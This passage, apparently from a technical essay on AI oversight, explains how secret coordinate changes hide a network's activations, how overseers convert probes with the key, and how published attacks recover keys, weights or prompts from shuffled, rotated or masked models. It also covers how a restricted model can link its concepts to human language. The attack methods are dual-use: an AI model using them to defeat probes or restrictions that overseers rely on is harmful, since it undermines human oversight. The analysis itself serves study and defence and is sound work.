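In the tiny network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the old activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and 2 apart. *T* changes these to (3, 2) and (1, 0), which are at an angle of about 34 degrees and about 2.8 apart. A rotation would have preserved the angle and the distance. It would also have preserved everything else that depends only on distances, such as which activations are nearest neighbours and the shape of the electricity network's ring of seven days.

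Linear readability survives any invertible matrix *T* because the probe can absorb the inverse:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b = (T^{-\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot(T\mathbf{z}) + b.$$

The right-hand side is another linear probe on the new activations, and it gives the same reading on every input. So if a linear probe for whether a house is empty existed in the old coordinates, a burglar who wants to know this can be sure that one also exists in the hidden coordinates.

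Some more complicated probes carry over too. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) asked which families of probes stay the same under any invertible linear map of the activations plus a constant shift. They considered families with a finite number of adjustable coefficients, in which sums and multiples of probes are also probes. Apart from the family containing only the zero probe, the only ones that qualify are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the case of degree one. Quadratic probes can separate groups that linear ones can't. On the ring of seven days, one straight line can cut off Tuesday and another can cut off Friday. Multiplying the two linear functions gives a quadratic probe that is negative for those two days and positive for the other five. Any invertible linear scrambling of the activations must therefore also have a quadratic probe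 for those two days. A probe restricted to a few chosen products of activations may have no counterpart with the same products, because the scrambling spreads them over many others.

A nonlinear *T* can remove linear readability. Suppose the developer replaces two activations (*a*, *b*) with (*a*, *b* + *a*²). The state (3, 1) becomes (3, 10), and someone who knows the rule can recover the 1 by computing 10 − 3². No linear probe can recover *b* for all states. Different states remain different, so no information is lost, but reading *b* requires a quadratic probe. To ship such a network, the developer would also have to add steps that compute the square and subtract it again, and those steps would be open to inspection.

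François and Ravera list several quantities for which an outside party gets the same answer with or without the key. Rotating the residual stream in any way doesn't change the dot products between its vectors at different positions. The paired changes inside a head don't affect the product of its query and key matrices, multiplied in the right order, and the same is true of its value and output matrices.

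### Using the key

Every tool that works on the original coordinates has an exact counterpart in the hidden ones, and the key is enough to compute it. But different tools convert by different rules. Suppose an overseer of the tiny network wants to raise the first old activation by 1. In the original coordinates, this changes (3, 1) to (4, 1) and the output from 5 to 7. In the hidden coordinates, the overseer must add *T*(1, 0) = (2, 1), which changes (7, 4) to (9, 5) and gives the intended output, 3·9 − 4·5 = 7. Adding the converted probe (1, −1) instead would give (8, 3) and an output of 12.

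The list (1, 0) converts to (1, −1) as a probe and to (2, 1) as a push. Yao and colleagues observe that researchers routinely treat probes and pushes as the same kind of object, since a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Both convert in the same way under a rotation, so an overseer who has only dealt with rotated models might not notice the mistake until the developer switches to a more general *T*.

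Sweeney tested the conversion on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using an add-on that adapts it to judge whether a film review is positive. He reordered the model's coordinates, flipped some of their signs, and converted the add-on to match. Accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 94.5% originally. When he converted the add-on using the reordering but not the sign changes, accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as without the add-on. An overseer who loses only the list of signs may therefore have tools that no longer work at all.

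The converted tools need protection too. The probe (1, −1) is one row of *T*⁻¹, and anyone who steals it can read that concept without the rest of the key. It seems safer for the overseer to keep *T* and the original probes in a trusted place and convert activations there.

### When a direction belongs to the model

Researchers often describe a model's concepts geometrically. For example, they might find that the direction for "weekend" is nearly at right angles to the direction for "public holiday" and conclude that the model distinguishes the two. Yao and colleagues argue that such a claim describes the model only if it stays true under every change of coordinates that the architecture permits and that leaves the outputs unchanged. Otherwise the claim could be true of one copy of the model and false of another that behaves identically, so it would describe only one way of writing the model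 down.

Whether a claim holds in every permitted coordinate system depends on which part of the network it describes. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, the known changes are rotations and a uniform rescaling, which preserve angles, so claims about angles can hold there. Claims about angles between an attention head's keys fail, because the paired matrices can stretch the keys in almost any way. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored key vectors according to how similar their directions are. KeyDiff could discard different words in two copies of a model that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues propose comparing two keys by how much the attention scores would change, for the queries that actually occur, if one key replaced the other. This measure is the same in every permitted coordinate system.

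They consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people actually have. They accept this, but say that anyone who claims more must show that the geometry recurs across training runs. For most purposes, an overseer of a single restricted model doesn't need to claim more, because oversight only requires a probe that works on that copy. The argument matters more if a developer offers geometry as a safety case. A developer might report that a model's technical concepts lie at a wide angle from anything to do with people, and take this as evidence that the model can't easily connect them. But if the angle is measured at a place where the architecture allows stretching, a rewritten copy could have a narrow angle and exactly the same abilities.

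### From equal behaviour back to coordinates

The invariance proof shows that a change of coordinates leaves behaviour the same. Lee and Kondor proved a partial converse. Under certain assumptions, if two networks behave the same, their last layers can differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the outputs have adjustable offsets.

Their argument is short for a network without offsets. Let **z**(*x*) be the *d* activations in the last layer of one network, and let a matrix Λ turn them into output scores. The other network has activations **z**\*(*x*) and a matrix Λ\*, and the scores agree:

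$$\Lambda_*\mathbf{z}_*(x) = \Lambda\,\mathbf{z}(x).$$

Suppose *d* outputs have linearly independent rows in Λ. The same rows of Λ\* are also independent, so the two sets of rows form invertible matrices *L* and *L*\*. Solving for the second network's activations gives **z**\*(*x*) = *L*\*⁻¹*L* **z**(*x*), where *L*\*⁻¹*L* is the same for every input.

The proof requires the two last layers to have the same number of activations. The activations must also vary in all *d* directions over the inputs in question, and the scores must depend on every direction. The tiny network fails this last condition because it has only one output for two activations, so (3, 1) and (2.5, 0) both give 5. The electricity network has 24 outputs, so it could meet the condition with 20 activations in its last layer but not with 100. A language model that scores tens of thousands of possible next words will usually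 have enough outputs. If two networks agree only approximately, Lee and Kondor's bound on the mismatch between their last layers grows as the scores become less sensitive to the direction that affects them least.

Where the assumptions hold, a developer who keeps the outputs fixed cannot disguise the last layer with a nonlinear change of coordinates, so a linear probe can still read any concept it could read there before. Hiding that layer may be nearly pointless against someone who sees all the scores. If the scores depend on every direction in the layer, the activations are a linear function of the scores, and so is any linear probe's reading of them.

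The theorem also covers only the inputs on which the two networks agree. Two forecasters that match on every demand curve may have last layers that correspond perfectly for demand curves and not at all for newspaper text. Lee and Kondor leave open whether earlier layers correspond, and those layers could differ much more. One network might compute the weekend dip early and use it throughout, while another produces the same 24 forecasts without representing weekends separately until the end.

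## What hidden coordinates cost an outside party

A secret change of coordinates makes a stolen probe useless, so an outsider who wants to read the network needs a new probe. How hard that is depends on what else the outsider has. Intercepting data in transit yields only activations. An outsider who copies the transformed weights may also have a public relative of the model, such as the original model the developer started from, whose coordinates aren't hidden. An outsider with a complete copy can run it on any input.

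Nearly all the evidence comes from research with other aims, such as keeping users' text from the company that runs a model, or keeping a company's weights from the owner of the device that runs them. The attackers in that research try to recover text or weights rather than concepts like "weekend", but they have to get past the same kinds of transformation.

### Activations and nothing else

A thief who taps the household network's line can see clusters in the hidden activations, because a rotation preserves all distances and angles. But the thief doesn't know which house or day any cluster belongs to. To name the clusters, the thief could find a second collection of vectors that someone has already connected to human concepts, and try to align the two collections.

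Jha, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that text embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents whole passages, can be translated from one model to another without a single passage known to be embedded by both. Their method, vec2vec, starts with embeddings of different passages from models A and B, and trains a translator from A to B to meet three requirements. Translated vectors must be realistic enough to fool a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A vector translated to B and back must return to where it started. Passages whose vectors were close together before translation must stay close together afterward. The first requirement wouldn't be enough alone, because a translator could meet it by turning the vector for every sports article into a realistic vector for a recipe.

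In the best cases, the translated vector had a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means the same direction) with model B's own vector for the passage. For some pairs of models, vec2vec matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without error.

Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) describes the original training as unstable and requiring a lot of compute, and gets equal or better results with a linear map. It groups each pile into clusters, then pairs clusters across piles by comparing how similar each one is to the other clusters in its own pile. It uses these pairs to guess which vectors roughly correspond, fits a linear map to the guesses, and repeats both steps, using each map to improve the next guesses.

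A rotation can't stop a method like this. The pairing of clusters uses only similarities within a pile, which a rotation preserves, and the fitted map accounts for the rotation. A general invertible matrix distorts the similarities, but the thief can undo much of the distortion by *whitening* the activations, which means mixing and rescaling the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Whitening the original activations and the hidden ones gives results that differ only by a rotation. The thief would have to whiten the other model's vectors too, which may blur some of the structure that the two models share.

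The conditions vec2vec worked under are more of an obstacle, because both of its piles came from models that embed text, and from the same kind of text. There is little reason to expect the household network's activations to have the same geometry as embeddings of newspaper articles. A thief would probably do better to train a second demand forecaster on houses whose occupancy they know, align the stolen activations with that network's, and then use their own probe. The expectation that this would work is an extrapolation from text models, and the method would fail where the shared geometry is too symmetrical, as with a plain ring of seven days.

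### Shuffled activations

Several designs for private inference rely on shuffling a model's activations to protect its weights. They encrypt most of the computation but give the user's computer the shuffled activations so that it can do the nonlinear steps without encryption. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nonlinear steps account for 75–90% of the delay under full encryption, and that revealing the activations makes inference tens of times faster. A list of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ orderings, and the designers argued that a user who wanted to steal the weights would have almost no chance of guessing the right one.

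The attack by Li and colleagues puts shuffled activations into a consistent order without ever finding the original one. The attacker sends inputs that produce almost equal activations and matches the values across runs. Suppose one run gives (0.20, 0.90, 0.55) and the next, with a fresh shuffle, gives (0.54, 0.21, 0.91). In the order of the first list, the second must be (0.21, 0.91, 0.54). After enough runs, the attacker has many activation lists in the same order and can solve linear equations for the weights between the layers.

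Text consists of separate words, so two prompts rarely produce activations that are close enough. Li and colleagues get around this by using the encryption protocol's small random rounding errors. On GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia-70m, they aligned the lists with mean squared errors between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, and the queries cost about a dollar. The recovered weights compute the same function as the originals, although their rows and columns are in an unknown order.

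The number of possible keys doesn't measure how hard the outsider's task is, because the outsider needs a consistent set of coordinates but it doesn't have to be the developer's.

In *Hidden No More* (2025), Thomas and colleagues attack permutations from the server's side. The server runs a model with public weights on the shuffled activations of someone else's prompt. It can try every word in the vocabulary as the first word, keep the one whose activations match, and move on to the next word. If the user has shuffled the numbers within each list of activations, the server sorts both lists before comparing them. A 50-word prompt then takes at most 50 passes through the vocabulary, instead of a search through every possible prompt. The attack recovered prompts almost perfectly and also worked against some schemes that add noise.

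Sorting doesn't work against a rotation, because a rotation changes the values themselves. But a rotation preserves each list's length as a vector, and those lengths can reveal enough, as an experiment with rotated language models shows below.

### Transformed weights and a public relative

The shipped version of the tiny network contains the product *TW*. If the original matrix *W* is public, anyone can divide it out:

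$$(TW)\,W^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & -0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = T.$$

Developers have little reason to hide a model whose exact weights are public, but they often fine-tune a public model on private data and hide the result. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an image model typically changed the weights by an amount two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the weights themselves. The same division should therefore give nearly the right key.

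In the tiny network, the small error would absorb exactly what the fine-tuning had added, because a 2×2 key can absorb any change to a 2×2 matrix. But an attention head's weights usually form a matrix with many more rows than columns, so a key that acts on the columns can't absorb most of the change.

Guo and colleagues studied defences against model merging, in which people combine several fine-tuned versions of one public model by adding up their changes. To prevent this, a developer can apply secret invertible matrices to the attention layers and reorder the units elsewhere. The hidden model works as before, but merging it with others produces nonsense. To attack this defence, an outsider uses least squares to fit a matrix that brings each hidden attention matrix as close as possible to its public counterpart. To undo the reordering, the outsider matches each hidden unit with a public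 unit that has similar weights.

When models for eight image tasks were merged, accuracy on the hidden model's own task averaged 67.23% without hiding, 5.10% with a defence called MergeLock, and 66.39% after an attack on that defence. With the language model Qwen2-7B, the average scores over three tasks under the same conditions were 49.10%, 2.26% and 49.01%.

They also prove that the error in the recovered attention weights is never larger than the change made by fine-tuning. This guarantees very little, since an attacker who ignored the hidden weights and used the public ones would make an error of exactly that size. The accuracies are better evidence. Guo and colleagues also report that the attacked models performed almost as well on their own tasks as the originals.

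Their countermeasure adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the attention weights away from the public ones. The developer applies the secret matrices afterwards. The attack then restored the image models to only 27.42%. The separate models lost little, averaging 88.11% on their own tasks instead of 88.81%.

#### Changing the key often

A phone or laptop may have a small secure area in its processor that even the device's owner can't read. It is too slow to run a language model, so some designs keep only the light operations there and send the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip, with the weights transformed. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the weight transformations in seven such designs are all special cases of

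$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

Here *S* changes a few entries, *L* adds a pattern that a few vectors can describe, *D* rescales the columns and Π reorders them. The secure area holds all four and uses them to correct the results. The two added masks, *S* and *L*, do more than change the coordinates.

Even the full combination leaves the directions of the columns largely exposed. Multiplying the column (1, 2) by 3 gives (3, 6), which points the same way, and reordering changes only the column's position. Changing a few entries out of hundreds barely tilts a column, and *L* affects only a few of the available directions. The attack by Zhou and colleagues benefits when a design changes the key every few rounds, as several do to prevent an attacker from collecting observations under one key. The attack compares four differently hidden versions of the same weights and removes *L* by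 finding what they have in common. It then matches the columns with those of the public model and fine-tunes the result on less than 1% of the original training data.

Across four models and several tasks, the resulting copies averaged about 90% accuracy against every design tested. An attacker with the unhidden weights gets 91.11%, and one who fine-tunes the public model without using the hidden weights gets 62.51%. The main results come from a single run of each configuration. Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger scheme that mixes rows and columns, which reduces the attack's accuracy to 62.23%. They tested it only against the attack they had designed for the weaker schemes, and they don't claim it is secure in general. That caution seems wise because the designs they broke had also withstood their inventors' own attacks.

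#### A rotation that held up

Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) report the best result for a rotation in *Privacy from Symmetry*. Their system, Conjformer, protects a user who wants a server to run most of an open language model. The user's computer uses the model's public embedding table to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, then sends the vector to the server. Without protection, the server can identify the token by finding the nearest vector in that table.

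With Conjformer, the user first fine-tunes the model privately. They then choose a secret rotation *U* for the residual stream and further secret changes within each layer, and upload the transformed layers. After that, they send only rotated vectors and rotate the answers back. To make this work, Yukhimchuk and colleagues replaced the separate gains in each normalization step with a single number.

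The strongest attack they tried multiplies the hidden query and key matrices of each layer together. This cancels the layer's own secret rotation and leaves

$$\hat G_b = U\,G_b\,U^{\top}$$

for layer *b*, where *G* is the same product in the user's fine-tuned model. The attacker puts the public model's product in its place, which is nearly right if fine-tuning changed little. Since every layer involves the same *U*, the attacker can search for one rotation that fits them all.

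The experiments used medical abstracts. "Top-10" in the table means the right token was among the attacker's ten best guesses. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a positive change means the model predicts worse.

| Model | Top-10 without the rotation | Top-10 with it, best attack | Top-100 with it, best attack | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 1.0% | 3.0% | −0.07% |
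| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 1.0% | 5.5% | +0.40% |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | −0.40% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% | −1.00% |

According to the paper's summary, recovery falls from over 35% to at most 1.3%, while perplexity rises by 0.4%. The 35% figure holds for the GPT-2 models but not for Llama, where recovery was lower to begin with. Each run tested 128 tokens, so 1.3% is only one or two tokens, and differences between the low recovery rates mean little. The drop itself is large and appears in all four models.

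The rotation alone doesn't account for this. Yukhimchuk and colleagues fine-tuned with a high learning rate to move the weights far from the public ones, and they say this was necessary to weaken the attacks. If the user leaves the embedding table unchanged, an attacker can look up each vector's length in the public table and recover nearly 100% of the tokens, even with the rotation. The user also keeps the fine-tuned embedding table and the output layer locally, so the server never has a complete model to run its own sentences through.

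Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that the server can still observe the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them, repeated tokens, and the attention scores. In models that don't add a position to the embedding, a given token always produces the same rotated vector, as in a substitution cipher. The server can also record the attention scores that a token produces by itself and use them as a fingerprint. More fine-tuning changes the fingerprints, so the server would have to collect them again. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that reusing a key, or letting the server learn some of the text, may allow stronger attacks than the ones they tried.

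#### Adding noise

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue the defenders' side in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*. Their method, AloePri, also has the user transform an open model and upload it. The user replaces every token with another according to a secret table, adds random noise to the embedding and output weights, applies invertible matrices throughout, and reorders the attention heads and some blocks of coordinates within them. The noise makes the hidden model compute a slightly different function from the original.

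They removed some of these measures to see what each contributed. The attack tried to recover tokens from inside the model:

| Protection | Tokens recovered from attention scores | Tokens recovered from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 87.14% | 40.0% |
| Noise and invertible matrices | 87.14% | 0.82% |
| Noise, matrices and reordered heads and blocks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The matrices nearly stopped the attack on the hidden states but did not protect the attention scores, which they leave unchanged. An outsider who cannot read one quantity can try another, so a developer has to protect all of them.

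On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, AloePri reduced accuracy by between 0 and 3.5%, and an attack that compares the hidden weights with the public ones recovered 4.80% of tokens. On Qwen3-14B, the same attack recovered 25.05% of tokens, but only 1.62% of personal details such as names and addresses. The noise is essential, since the attack recovered over 30% of tokens from another model of similar size when the embeddings had half the recommended noise. Lin and colleagues say they aim to protect against attackers with limited means and don't promise security against the worst case.

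The defences that worked best all moved the hidden weights further from the public ones, using fast fine-tuning, a penalty or noise. All of these change the model's function, if only slightly. Without them, an invertible reparametrization is weak protection for a model with a close public relative, because an attacker can recover most of the key from the relative.

A restricted model that its developers train from scratch may have no such relative. An outsider would then be worse off than the attackers in these experiments, unless the developers published or lost control of an earlier version whose coordinates weren't hidden. The outsider could also train a similar network on similar data, but separately trained networks usually correspond less closely than a model and its fine-tuned descendant.

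### A complete runnable copy

A thief who can run the whole model can choose inputs whose meaning they know, so they need neither a related model nor a matching geometry.

Take the tiny network again. Suppose the thief knows that the concept has the value 3 on the input (2, 1) and the value 1 on the input (1, 0). They run both inputs and record the hidden activations, (7, 4) and (3, 2). A probe (*a*, *b*) has to satisfy

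$$7a + 4b = 3,\qquad 3a + 2b = 1.$$

Doubling the second equation and subtracting it from the first gives *a* = 1, and then *b* = −1. So the thief has found (1, −1), the same probe the overseer calculated with the key. On a third input, (0, 1), the hidden activations are (1, 0) and the probe returns 1, which is correct.

The thief still lacks the other row of *T*⁻¹, (−1, 2). They would need it only to read the other activation, and they could work it out from two labels for that activation.

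With *d* activations, *d* exact labels are enough to determine the probe if the activations on those inputs are linearly independent. A probe with an adjustable constant needs *d* + 1, under a similar condition. Real labels are less exact, because a house is either occupied or empty and the network tracks this imperfectly, so the thief needs more examples and fits the probe by least squares.

Hiding the coordinates with a linear transformation doesn't increase the number of examples an outside party needs to fit a linear probe. Every linear probe in the original coordinates has an exact counterpart in the hidden ones, so once there are enough examples to determine the probe, a least-squares fit makes the same predictions in either set of coordinates.

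Hidden coordinates can affect the fit when examples are scarce, because researchers then often add a penalty on large coefficients. A rotation leaves the usual penalty unchanged, so the predictions still agree, but a matrix that stretches some directions can make the fit better or worse. The thief also can't rely on checking the units one at a time. That would have worked if a single original unit had tracked whether anyone was home, but a rotation generally spreads that information over many units.

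Collecting labels is likely to be the larger part of the thief's work, and obfuscation doesn't affect it. The thief could collect about 1,100 labelled days in a year from their own house and those of two friends. Restricting the model doesn't make this harder either, because the thief supplies the knowledge about people. An overseer who has lost the key can likewise refit the probes from labelled inputs.

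A nonlinear scrambling would have the same weakness. A runnable copy has to contain the steps that undo the scrambling, or its later layers couldn't produce the right forecasts. The thief can place a probe after those steps or fit a nonlinear probe before them. This may take more work and more examples than a linear fit, but the thief can run the model as often as they like to produce training data.

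The remaining option is to withhold something the model needs to run, as Conjformer's user does with the embedding table and the output layer. The utility could keep the household network's first and last layers on its own computers. A thief who stole the rest would have to guess what goes in and what comes out, at least until they got access to the service as a customer.

### Encryption and trusted hardware

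Cryptography can hide the activations themselves. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secure multiparty computation splits each number into random-looking shares, so that one computer might hold 12 and another −7 in place of 5, and they calculate together without either one holding the 5. Someone who steals only one computer's shares can't measure distances between activations or fit a probe to them. Unlike a change of coordinates, this protection has mathematical guarantees, under stated assumptions about the attacker.

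Encryption slows the computation. Lin and colleagues cite a system called BumbleBee that combines the two techniques and takes about eight minutes to generate one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A small forecaster that runs once a day would have far less to compute, so a utility might be able to use encryption where a chatbot company can't.

Trusted hardware is much faster. It runs the model inside a protected part of a processor, which is meant to keep out even the computer's owner. Lin and colleagues describe one such system, PipeLLM, which slows models of 13 to 175 billion parameters by less than 20%. But it needs graphics chips with built-in protection, and many existing data centres have older chips. On devices with only a small secure area, designers instead send transformed weights outside it, the arrangement that Zhou and colleagues broke. Yukhimchuk and colleagues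 add that the user must trust the hardware and a lot of software, and that timing and resource use may still leak sensitive details.

Neither method stops someone who sees the forecasts from guessing that a house is empty.

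## How a model can connect two sets of concepts by itself

A thief who steals the electricity-forecasting network has to search its activations for the weekend dip, but no one has to do this search if the network itself learns the word "weekend". Training adjusts the network's representation of the word until the forecasts improve, and the quickest way to improve them is often to make the word act on the dip.

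### A notice in place of the readings

Suppose the utility adds a text input and keeps training the network. On some days the meters fail, and the network has to make its forecast from a staff notice that says "closed". To keep the arithmetic short, let it forecast only midday demand, in megawatts, as

$$\hat y = 40 + 50u,$$

where *u* is the dip. On a Thursday *u* is 0.9 and the forecast is 85. On a Sunday *u* is 0.2 and the forecast is 50. The network learned the factor 50 from demand data, before it received any text.

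The text input gives each word a vector, a list of adjustable numbers that start out random. Suppose only one number in the vector for "closed" matters here. Call it *s*, and let the network use it as the value of *u* when the readings are missing. It starts at 0.6, so the forecast is 70, but the actual demand *y* turns out to be 50. Training then moves *s* a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error:

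$$s \leftarrow s - \eta\cdot 50\,(\hat y - y).$$

With a step size η of 0.0002, *s* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the next forecast for a closed day is 60. Two more closed days bring *s* to 0.3 and then 0.25. Eventually *s* settles at 0.2, the value a real Sunday produces. The word now has the same effect on the dip as a Sunday's demand curve, so the network has linked its old quantity to the new word.

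The update uses the factor 50 because that is how strongly the forecast responds to *u*. The training software finds this factor by working backwards through the network's weights. Neither the software nor the network has to identify *u* as related to weekends, and neither translates an activation into words at any step.

The network could also learn a direct route that bypasses the dip, by adding a number *c* to the forecast whenever the notice says "closed". If *c* starts at zero and training adjusts it with the same step size, then after the first closed day *c* has moved the forecast by 0.004 megawatts, while the change in *s* has moved it by 10. Training changes the forecast faster through the dip because the network already has a strong connection from the dip to the forecast. If the factor were 0.5 instead of 50, the direct route would change the forecast four times as fast as the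 route through the dip. So reuse is only a tendency, and its strength depends partly on the scale on which the network stores the dip.

Reusing the dip is also easier for the full network because the dip already shapes all 24 of its hourly forecasts. With a direct route, the network would have to learn 24 separate adjustments from a few closed days.

### Timetables without matching demand

Each notice came with a day's demand, which served as an anchor. Suppose the utility instead mixes undated bus timetables into the training data and has the network predict each day's service from the days before. Nothing indicates which timetable belongs with which demand curve. Buses are frequent on five days and sparse on two, so the network must track a seven-day cycle, as it already does for demand. If the symbol for sparse service happens to push the dip down a little, the predictions may improve,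 and training will strengthen the push. But the network could also build a separate cycle for buses.

The order of unlabelled data can contain enough information to match one set of concepts to another. Pickett, Nain and colleagues, in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, gave a small network a long stream of letter images that spelled out Wikipedia text. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, so that general knowledge of images wouldn't help. They labelled none of the images, but they gave the network a fixed table of how often each letter follows another in English. For example, *h* follows *t* about 14% of the time. They trained the network to make its guesses about successive images agree with the table.

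The network identified 82% of new handwritten letters correctly, compared with 3.8% by chance. When photographs replaced the handwritten letters, with apples for *a* and beds for *f*, it identified 23%. Letter frequencies alone wouldn't have been enough, because *l* and *h* are almost equally common. As with vec2vec, the match came from patterns within each collection, without any known pairs.

The table of letter pairs stands for what a restricted model already knows, and the images stand for the new human material. However, Pickett and colleagues supplied the table themselves and designed the training to match it. They also trained 64 copies from different random starting points and kept the best, because a single run could get stuck on a bad solution. A network trained only to predict bus timetables gets none of this help.

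### One language written twice

Experiments with copied languages test whether ordinary training makes the connection without such help. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) used a design they credit to Karthikeyan K and colleagues (2020) and to Dufter and Schütze (2020). They gave every word or piece of a word in a set of English books a second symbol. "Dog" might be symbol 17 in the first copy of English and symbol 16,017 in the second. They wrote each passage in only one of the two copies. The model therefore received two languages with identical grammar and meaning, but no shared symbols and no translations.

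Their standard model had 85 million parameters, not counting the word vectors, and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. The table gives its perplexity (lower is better). The copies are equivalent, so both can be compared with the results for one copy alone.

| Training text | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy only, 1.2 billion tokens | 21.9 | – |
| One copy only, half as many tokens | 25.3 | – |
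| One copy only, a tenth as many tokens | 48.4 | – |
| Both copies, 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Both copies, 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 |
| Only the first copy, then only the second | over 1 billion | 31.4 |
| 90/10, then 10/90 | 26.5 | 24.4 |

With an even split, the model failed to connect the copies. The vectors of matching words had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, so they were practically unrelated. Training on both copies slightly hurt performance, since a model trained on only one copy, with half as many tokens, reached a better perplexity.

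With a 90/10 split, the model reached a perplexity on the rarer copy that would have taken about twice as much text if it had trained on that copy alone. Matching words now had an average similarity of 0.28, although in an appendix Schäfer and colleagues give this figure for a 95/5 split. They also compared the changes that matching passages in the two copies would make to the model's weights. The similarity of these changes rose from 0.07 with the even split to 0.53 with the uneven one, so training on a passage in one copy was much more likely to also improve the model on the other.

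It isn't clear why the uneven split helps. A plausible explanation is that the model learns English from the common copy and reuses that knowledge for the rare copy, which has too little text to build a separate version. Limited capacity may also matter. When Schäfer and colleagues made ten copies and used them equally, the model did as well on each as a model trained on that copy alone with about 1.7 times as much text. When one copy made up half the data, the figure for the other nine rose to about 3.6. Perplexities on these nine were also better than in the equal mixture, even though the model saw only a little over half as much text in each.

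A restricted model's training would be very uneven, with a great deal of technical data and then some human material. The order of the data matters. When Schäfer and colleagues trained a model only on the first copy and then only on the second, it lost the first copy almost completely. It also did worse on the second than a model trained from scratch on the same amount of text. They suggest that the lower learning rate in the second half of training may be the cause. Keeping a little of each copy in the mixture throughout prevented both problems. So if a utility switched its model's training data from demand curves to newspapers, the model might forecast poorly and form few links between the two sets of concepts. Adding newspapers while keeping the curves would create better conditions for linking.

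They also tried word2vec, an older and much simpler method that only learns word vectors. The uneven split didn't bring its vectors together, and they suspect this is because the two copies share no weights in word2vec. That fits the notice example, where the word moved toward the dip because it affected the forecast through weights the network already used for demand. If the utility gave the text a separate route to the forecast, training would be much less likely to connect the word with the dip.

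The effect was weaker for English and French. When French made up 10% of the mixture and the two languages shared no symbols, the model's French improved only as much as it would have with 5% more French text. When the languages shared the word pieces that occur in both, the improvement was equivalent to 27% more French text. Longer training removed the benefit, but a larger model increased it. Schäfer and colleagues found no evidence that uneven data brought the model's internal representations of English and French closer together.

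### Facts that don't cross over

A model can apply what it knows about grammar to both a language and a copy of that language without being able to apply the same facts to both. *PREALIGN* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 150 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million tokens of a copy with its own symbols. The model reached a perplexity of 21.6 on the copy, compared with 47.2 for a model trained on the copy alone. The vectors of matching words moved closer together during training, although nothing in the data paired them.

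Li and colleagues then taught the model invented facts in English and tested it on them in the copy. It picked the true statement out of four 26.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The model had connected the two vocabularies well enough to predict text, but it could barely use in the copy the facts it had learned in English.

Accuracy on the invented facts rose to 90.3% when they gave the model a dictionary at the start. Before the main training, they trained it to produce similar activations for matching words, and later they occasionally replaced a word in the input with its match. Accuracy was still 80.2% when the dictionary covered only the most common quarter of the words. When they aligned the words after the main training instead, accuracy was only 28.4%.

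A restricted model may still share facts well, even though it gets its human material late. The late alignment in *PREALIGN* had to join two vocabularies that the model had already learned to use separately, whereas a restricted model has no earlier use of human words to undo. Size may matter too. Li and colleagues found that, with Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian and no dictionary, a model with 150 million parameters scored close to chance, while one with 1.3 billion got between 44% and 50% right.

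#### Unified and separate representations

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, studied the same failure in models small enough to train many times with different data. Most had about 2 million parameters. The data were invented births and deaths, each with a city and a year, written in two artificial "languages" that used different strings of words for the same fact. Blum and colleagues varied the share of parallel facts, which appeared in both languages, from 0 to 30%. They then asked the models for each of the other facts in the language it had not appeared in.

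The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other language. One model recalled all of the years across languages but not all of the cities, so a network can link one kind of information and fail to fully link another.

The difference showed up in the activations just before the model gave its answer. In models that transferred facts well, the activations for the same fact were similar in both languages. In the others, the activations grouped mainly by language. Blum and colleagues measured this with a *unification score*, which averages the following ratio over facts:

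$$\frac{\text{similarity between the two languages' versions of the fact}}{\text{similarity among versions within one language}}.$$

If the similarity between languages is 0.6 and the similarity within one is 0.8, the score is their ratio, 0.75. A score near 1 means that the language a fact is in makes little difference to the activations. An untrained network also scores about 1 because it doesn't distinguish the languages yet, so the score is informative only once the model has learned the facts.

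Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on facts from the other language, and a version that compares weight changes instead of activations had a correlation of 0.94. The models that transferred badly went through an early phase in which their activations depended more on language than on meaning. Training on ten times as many facts, or for ten times as long, didn't improve transfer.

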